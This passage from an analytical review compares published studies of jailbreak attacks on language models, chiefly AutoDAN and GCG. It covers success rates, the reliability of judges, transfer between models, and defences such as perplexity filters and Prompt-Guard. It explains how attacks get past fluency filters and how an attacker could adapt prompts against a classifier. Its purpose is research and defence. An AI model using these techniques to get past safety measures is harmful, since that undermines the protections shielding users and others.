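But it isn't clear that HarmBench used this prompt. Mazeika and colleagues describe the Llama 2 models' safety training but give no system prompt, and Zhou and colleagues don't state one for EasyJailbreak either. If HarmBench included the default prompt and EasyJailbreak left it out, that would explain most of the disagreement. Early stopping, which made a large difference in Lin and colleagues' tests, could explain some of the rest.

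It would still be unclear why the same conditions hurt GCG so much less. GCG may be less affected because it can put any token anywhere in its suffix, while AutoDAN can only recombine rewordings of a single DAN prompt. If Llama 2 refuses everything that resembles that prompt, AutoDAN can't produce a jailbreak that works.

### Retests in 2026

Two studies from 2026 retested AutoDAN, both on a set of 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) ran it on seven open models with the settings from AutoDAN's official code. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. None of the requests succeeded when sent without a jailbreak prompt.

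AutoDAN succeeded on 86% of requests against Qwen 2.5 7B, 82% against Vicuna 7B and 54% against Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 16% against Llama 2 7B, 8% against Mistral 7B, and none against Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 13B, although EasyJailbreak had recorded 72% on Llama 2 13B.

The Mistral figure is even stranger. In HarmBench, AutoDAN succeeded on 93% of short requests against the same version of the model. Mistral was also vulnerable in the new study, where another attack succeeded on 98% of requests. Accepting only a perfect score from the judge would lower the rate somewhat, but AutoDAN still reached 82% on Vicuna under that rule. The attack may have run differently on Mistral, but the published settings don't show how.

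Park and colleagues mainly tested whether ordinary system prompts change the results. They kept each jailbreak prompt fixed and used the system prompt to give the target model one of five personalities, such as an agreeable or an anxious one. AutoDAN's success rate ranged from 2% to 58% across personalities on Llama 3.1, but only from 16% to 18% on Llama 2 7B. So if a system prompt caused the HarmBench result, it was probably because of its safety instructions rather than just the extra text.

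In October, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and the newer Qwen3 8B. It used three judges: a keyword check, a trained classifier, and Qwen3 30B, a larger model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. AutoDAN ran for its usual 100 rounds, with 256 candidates in each. GCG ran for only 250 steps, a quarter of the number Liu and colleagues had used, but still did better than AutoDAN on Llama 2.

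The results for Llama 2 7B now look like this:

| Study | Requests | Judge | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | Keywords | 60.8% | 45.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 65.6% | 43.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4 Turbo | 51% | 46% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 400 new ones | Trained classifier | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| Park and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4, top score only | 16% | Not tested |
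| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Keywords | 4% | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Trained classifier | 0% | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Qwen3 30B | 0% | 18% |

The two keyword results are the most informative to compare because the requests come from the same collection and the judges work the same way. GCG's success rate fell from 45% to 34%, which is unsurprising with fewer steps and only 50 requests. AutoDAN's fell from 61% to 4%. The judge and the requests can't plausibly explain a drop that large, so most of it must come from how Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack or the model. They list their sampling settings for Llama 2 but no system prompt, and they drew one reply per prompt with some randomness, so a prompt that usually worked could fail by chance.

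On Vicuna, which attack does better depends on the judge. AutoDAN's success rate is 100% to GCG's 90% when judged by keywords and 64% to 34% when judged by Qwen3, but only 4% to 36% when judged by the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their judges against human labels, so they can't tell which one is right. Park and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92% and a keyword check on only 62%. The keyword check counted as successes more than half of the replies that the experts considered failures.

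Errors of this kind can accumulate when an attack gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so the keyword rate was 100%, although some of the replies were incoherent. When Qwen3 judged the replies, the success rate was 50%. AutoDAN also tries many prompts, and its search can stop at a reply that passes the keyword check without complying with the request. Its keyword rates, including the 60.8% on Llama 2, are therefore likely to be less reliable than a keyword rate from a single attempt.

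## What readability gained: filters, transfer and reuse

AutoDAN's prompts read far more naturally than GCG's. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure perplexity and found that, on Llama 2, AutoDAN-HGA's prompts averaged 54 and GCG's averaged 1,028. The handwritten DAN prompt scored 23, so evolution made the text somewhat less fluent. GCG's average varied with the target, from 459 on Guanaco to 1,532 on Vicuna.

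Part of the gap probably comes from length. GPT-2 predicts later tokens better because it has more text to go on, so longer prompts tend to have lower perplexity. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 17 attacks, found that AutoDAN's prompts average more than 300 tokens, while GCG adds about 20 tokens to a short request. Even the four-word example "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, more than twice AutoDAN's average. A few odd word choices also have little effect on a long prompt's score.

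### Filters, paraphrasing and further training

Liu and colleagues repeated their attacks with a perplexity filter in front of each model. Like Jain and colleagues, they based the threshold on the plain AdvBench requests. AutoDAN's success rates did not change. GCG's keyword rate fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna, from 98% to about 40% on Guanaco, and from 45% to zero on Llama 2.

These results explain the claim in the paper's introduction that AutoDAN beats the baseline by 60%. With the filter on, AutoDAN-HGA leads GCG by about 58 percentage points on Vicuna and Guanaco and by 61 on Llama 2. Without it, the lead averages only about five points. The 60% therefore measures how much the filter weakens GCG, and is weak evidence of which attack is stronger on an unprotected model.

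Surprisingly many GCG prompts passed the filter on Vicuna and Guanaco, given that Jain and colleagues found that at most 1% passed a similar one. Early stopping may be the reason. GCG starts from a placeholder suffix of repeated exclamation marks, which is easy for GPT-2 to predict. Vicuna and Guanaco are quick to jailbreak, so GCG may often have stopped while much of the placeholder was still there. Llama 2 takes longer, which would leave more time for gibberish to replace the placeholder.

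Liu and colleagues also tried two other defences on Vicuna, using 100 requests and the keyword rate:

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN-HGA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | 6% | 68% |
| Adversarial training | 94% | 93% |

In the paraphrasing defense, GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each prompt before Vicuna received it. It usually dropped GCG's suffix as garbled text, but it kept the meaning of AutoDAN's prompts, and most of them still worked. AutoDAN's success rate did fall by 29 points, so the attack depends partly on exact wording. Adversarial training, which here meant fine-tuning Vicuna on data that included harmful prompts, barely affected either attack.

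### Is readable text hard to detect?

Some defences, unlike a perplexity filter, check what a prompt asks for or whether it resembles a known jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences against attacks on 160 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table includes PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreak prompts and revises them using another model's scores. The rates for AutoDAN and GCG are averages over five open models, and those for PAIR are averages over nine models, so the changes within each column are more informative than the differences between columns.

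| Defence | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 57% | 64% |
| Perplexity filter | 70% | 9% | 64% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 69% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 36% | 17% | 33% |
| Erase-and-check | 1% | 46% | 33% |
| Prompt-Guard | 0% | 12% | 56% |
| All eight together | 0% | 2% | 16% |

The perplexity filter had no effect on AutoDAN, as in the original paper. But Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks, stopped it completely. Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety check on what remains, stopped nearly all of its attacks.

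Chu and colleagues attribute this to the starting prompt. Attacks that begin with a handwritten jailbreak produce prompts that resemble one another and differ from ordinary questions, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. AutoDAN's prompts can therefore pass a filter that measures fluency and still be flagged by a classifier trained on many jailbreaks. PAIR's prompts are also readable, but they don't come from a fixed template, and Prompt-Guard missed most of them.

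There are two reasons not to take the zero at face value. Chu and colleagues measured how many attacks each defence stopped, which doesn't show how many harmless prompts it would also block. They also didn't let AutoDAN adapt to the defences. An attacker who could query Prompt-Guard might discard every candidate it flagged and keep evolving the rest.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues, does let attacks adapt, though only to a fluency filter. The filter counts how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a collection of a trillion tokens. Write $C(a)$ for the number of times token $a$ occurs and $C(a,b)$ for the number of times $b$ directly follows it. The estimated probability of $b$ after $a$ is

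$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}.$$

If "water" occurs 1,000 times and "water the" 50 times, "the" has a probability of 1/20 after "water". The filter uses these probabilities to calculate the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any stretch exceeds a threshold. The threshold lets through 99.9% of ordinary text but still stops nearly all unmodified GCG prompts.

Boreiko and colleagues then changed five attacks so that each kept only candidates that passed the filter. They tested them on 300 HarmBench requests and ten models, using HarmBench's classifier to judge success. PRS, which adjusts a suffix by random search, had the highest average success rate, at 89% without the filter and 82% when adapted to it. GCG fell from 28% to 24%, and AutoDAN, in third place, fell from 22% to 19%. PAIR stayed at 13%, and BEAST, another attack designed to produce fluent text,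 stayed at 10%.

GCG can get past a fluency filter if the attacker adapts it to the filter. The original comparison used GCG without this adaptation, so AutoDAN's large lead under the filter was over an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Jain and colleagues had failed to make GCG both fluent and effective, and Boreiko and colleagues argue that such failures gave a false sense of security.

GCG's lead over AutoDAN in the new test comes entirely from Meta's six Llama models, where adapted GCG averaged a 13% success rate and adapted AutoDAN 2%. On the other four models, AutoDAN averaged 46% and GCG 40%. All ten models had Llama 2's safety system prompt, so AutoDAN's near-total failure on the Llama models fits the suspicion that this prompt hurt it in HarmBench. But the test had no run without it, and AutoDAN still reached 55% on Vicuna 13B with the prompt.

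Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that optimise individual tokens beat attacks designed to be fluent. PRS is not a clear-cut example of token optimisation, because it places its optimised suffix inside a handwritten template. Chu and colleagues tested the same attack under the name LAA, and Prompt-Guard cut its success rate from 87% to zero. PRS performed best against the fluency filter, but a classifier trained on jailbreaks could therefore recognise it just as well as AutoDAN.

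A stricter fluency filter would block more attacks but also reject more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. Even the lenient version rejected 29% of the HarmBench requests after translation into German and 69% after translation into Finnish, because its token counts came mostly from English text.

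*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence, was less effective against AutoDAN than against its rivals. It has a language model summarise each prompt in a structured form and then rebuild the prompt from the summary. It blocks the prompt if the rebuilt version lacks important content, or if a separate check finds the original harmful. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the protected model, it stopped every prompt in a fixed set of GCG attacks but only reduced the success rate of handwritten DAN prompts from 43% to 25%. Yin and colleagues explain that role-play often leaves a prompt coherent, so little is lost when the system rebuilds it.

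Yin and colleagues also let three attacks optimise against the full defence on 100 requests. AutoDAN-GA succeeded on 22%, PAIR on 10% and LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreaks, on 4%. They don't give matching rates without the defence, so it's unclear how much protection it gave. They describe the test as black-box, although AutoDAN normally needs token probabilities, and they don't say what they used as its fitness score.

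### Transfer to other models

Liu and colleagues also expected readable prompts to transfer better. They evolved prompts against one model, then sent them to another with the same requests. The table gives keyword rates for these prompts and, for comparison, for the unevolved DAN prompt.

| Made against | Tested on | GCG | AutoDAN-HGA | DAN prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B | 11.9% | 70.6% | 36.2% |
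| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | 2.7% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | 13.7% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Guanaco 7B | 11.5% | 73.1% | 36.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.5% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | Near zero | 0.8% | Not reported |

AutoDAN transferred much better than GCG to Vicuna, Guanaco and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It hardly transferred to Llama 2 or the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where four of the 520 requests succeeded. Liu and colleagues accept that transfer to GPT-4 is poor and say their main aim was to test models whose internals are available.

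Some of the apparent transfer from Llama 2 to Vicuna occurs because Vicuna is easier to jailbreak. The prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked on 316 requests with that model and 379 with Vicuna, so at least 63 of them failed on Llama 2 but worked on Vicuna. A prompt that has come only partway towards breaking Llama 2 is often enough to break Vicuna.

The comparison also uses a weak form of GCG. Zou and colleagues designed a version that optimises one suffix against several models and many requests at once to make the suffix transfer. Liu and colleagues ran GCG on one model and one request at a time. This is a fair match for how AutoDAN works, but it doesn't show how well GCG can transfer.

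### Reuse on other requests

An attacker with a prompt that works for many requests doesn't need to run a new search for each one. Liu and colleagues took the prompt made for each request and tried it on the next 20 in AdvBench, on the same model. On Llama 2, AutoDAN-HGA's keyword rate was 28.1%, compared with 12.9% for GCG and 2.3% for the unevolved DAN prompt. On Vicuna the rates were 81.0%, 30.6% and 34.2% respectively, so a reused GCG suffix did slightly worse than the unevolved DAN prompt, which is freely available online.

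AutoDAN kept more than four-fifths of its original success rate on Vicuna but less than half on Llama 2. Chu and colleagues counted 24 AdvBench requests about bombs alone, so some of the next 20 requests would have been very similar to the first. This probably raised the reuse rates of both attacks.

### Less overfitting, or a good template?

Liu and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting. GCG picks each token for its effect on one model, so the suffix may exploit quirks that other models don't have. AutoDAN chooses among whole sentences and ordinary words, which are more likely to exploit weaknesses that models share. As support, they cite Zou and colleagues' observation that suffixes optimised on several models transfer better and may also be more meaningful.

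But AutoDAN's prompts, unlike GCG's, also evolved from a human-written jailbreak that already worked on several models. DAN alone succeeded on 36.2% of requests on Guanaco, about half the rate of the AutoDAN prompts transferred from Vicuna. A DAN prompt is also meant for reuse, so prompts evolved from it would probably work for requests other than the one they evolved with.

The DAN template doesn't fully explain AutoDAN's results on GPT-3.5, where unevolved DAN almost never worked but most of AutoDAN's prompts did. Liu and colleagues also sent GPT-3.5 the prompts from their component tests on Llama 2. Prompts that the basic genetic algorithm evolved from a plainer instruction to answer every query reached a keyword rate of 30.2%, nearly twice GCG's. Starting from DAN raised this to 45.4%. Readable prompts evidently transferred without DAN, although the plainer instruction was also a readable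 text chosen for the purpose.

Another possible explanation for DAN's poor result on GPT-3.5 is that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse the prompt, which was famous by then. In that case, much of AutoDAN's gain could have come from rewording a known text enough to avoid the trained refusal. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by having GPT-4 reword the DAN prompt and testing the results on GPT-3.5 without any evolution, but they report no such test.

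The overfitting account fits the Llama 2 results less well. On Llama 2, prompts evolved against that model had a keyword rate of 60.8%, while prompts evolved against Vicuna had a rate of 6.3%. AutoDAN's prompts are therefore quite specific to their target when the target is difficult. This may be because the search stops at the first success, so a prompt evolved against Vicuna never has to become strong enough to work on Llama 2.

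Chu and colleagues' transfer tests also suggest that the template affects the success rate, sometimes by lowering it. They sent prompts made against Vicuna to eight other models. AutoDAN had an average success rate of 55%, GCG 35%, and the same questions with no jailbreak 40%. The no-jailbreak rate is high because some of the questions were mild enough for models to answer most of the time. Adding an AutoDAN prompt raised the success rate from 38% to 87% on ChatGLM3 and from 49% to 80% on DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it from 39% to 30% on Llama 3 and from 38% to 34% on GPT-4. Chu and colleagues suspect that strongly aligned models have learned to refuse the jailbreak text itself.

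In the same test, an attack called TAP averaged 54%, almost the same as AutoDAN. TAP has a language model write and revise prompts, much as PAIR does, and needs no handwritten jailbreak to start from. GPTFuzzer, which does start from handwritten jailbreaks, averaged 41%. An attack can therefore transfer well without a human template, and using one doesn't guarantee good transfer. AutoDAN's template most likely helped a lot on models that didn't recognise it, with evolution accounting for the rest of its success.

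### Successors

Later methods reduced this dependence on a single template. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) and AutoDAN-Reasoning (2025), which have the same first author as AutoDAN, use language models to develop and combine jailbreak strategies. They work without a fixed starting prompt and need only the target's text output. ForgeDAN (2025) keeps the evolutionary approach but makes a wider range of changes to the text.
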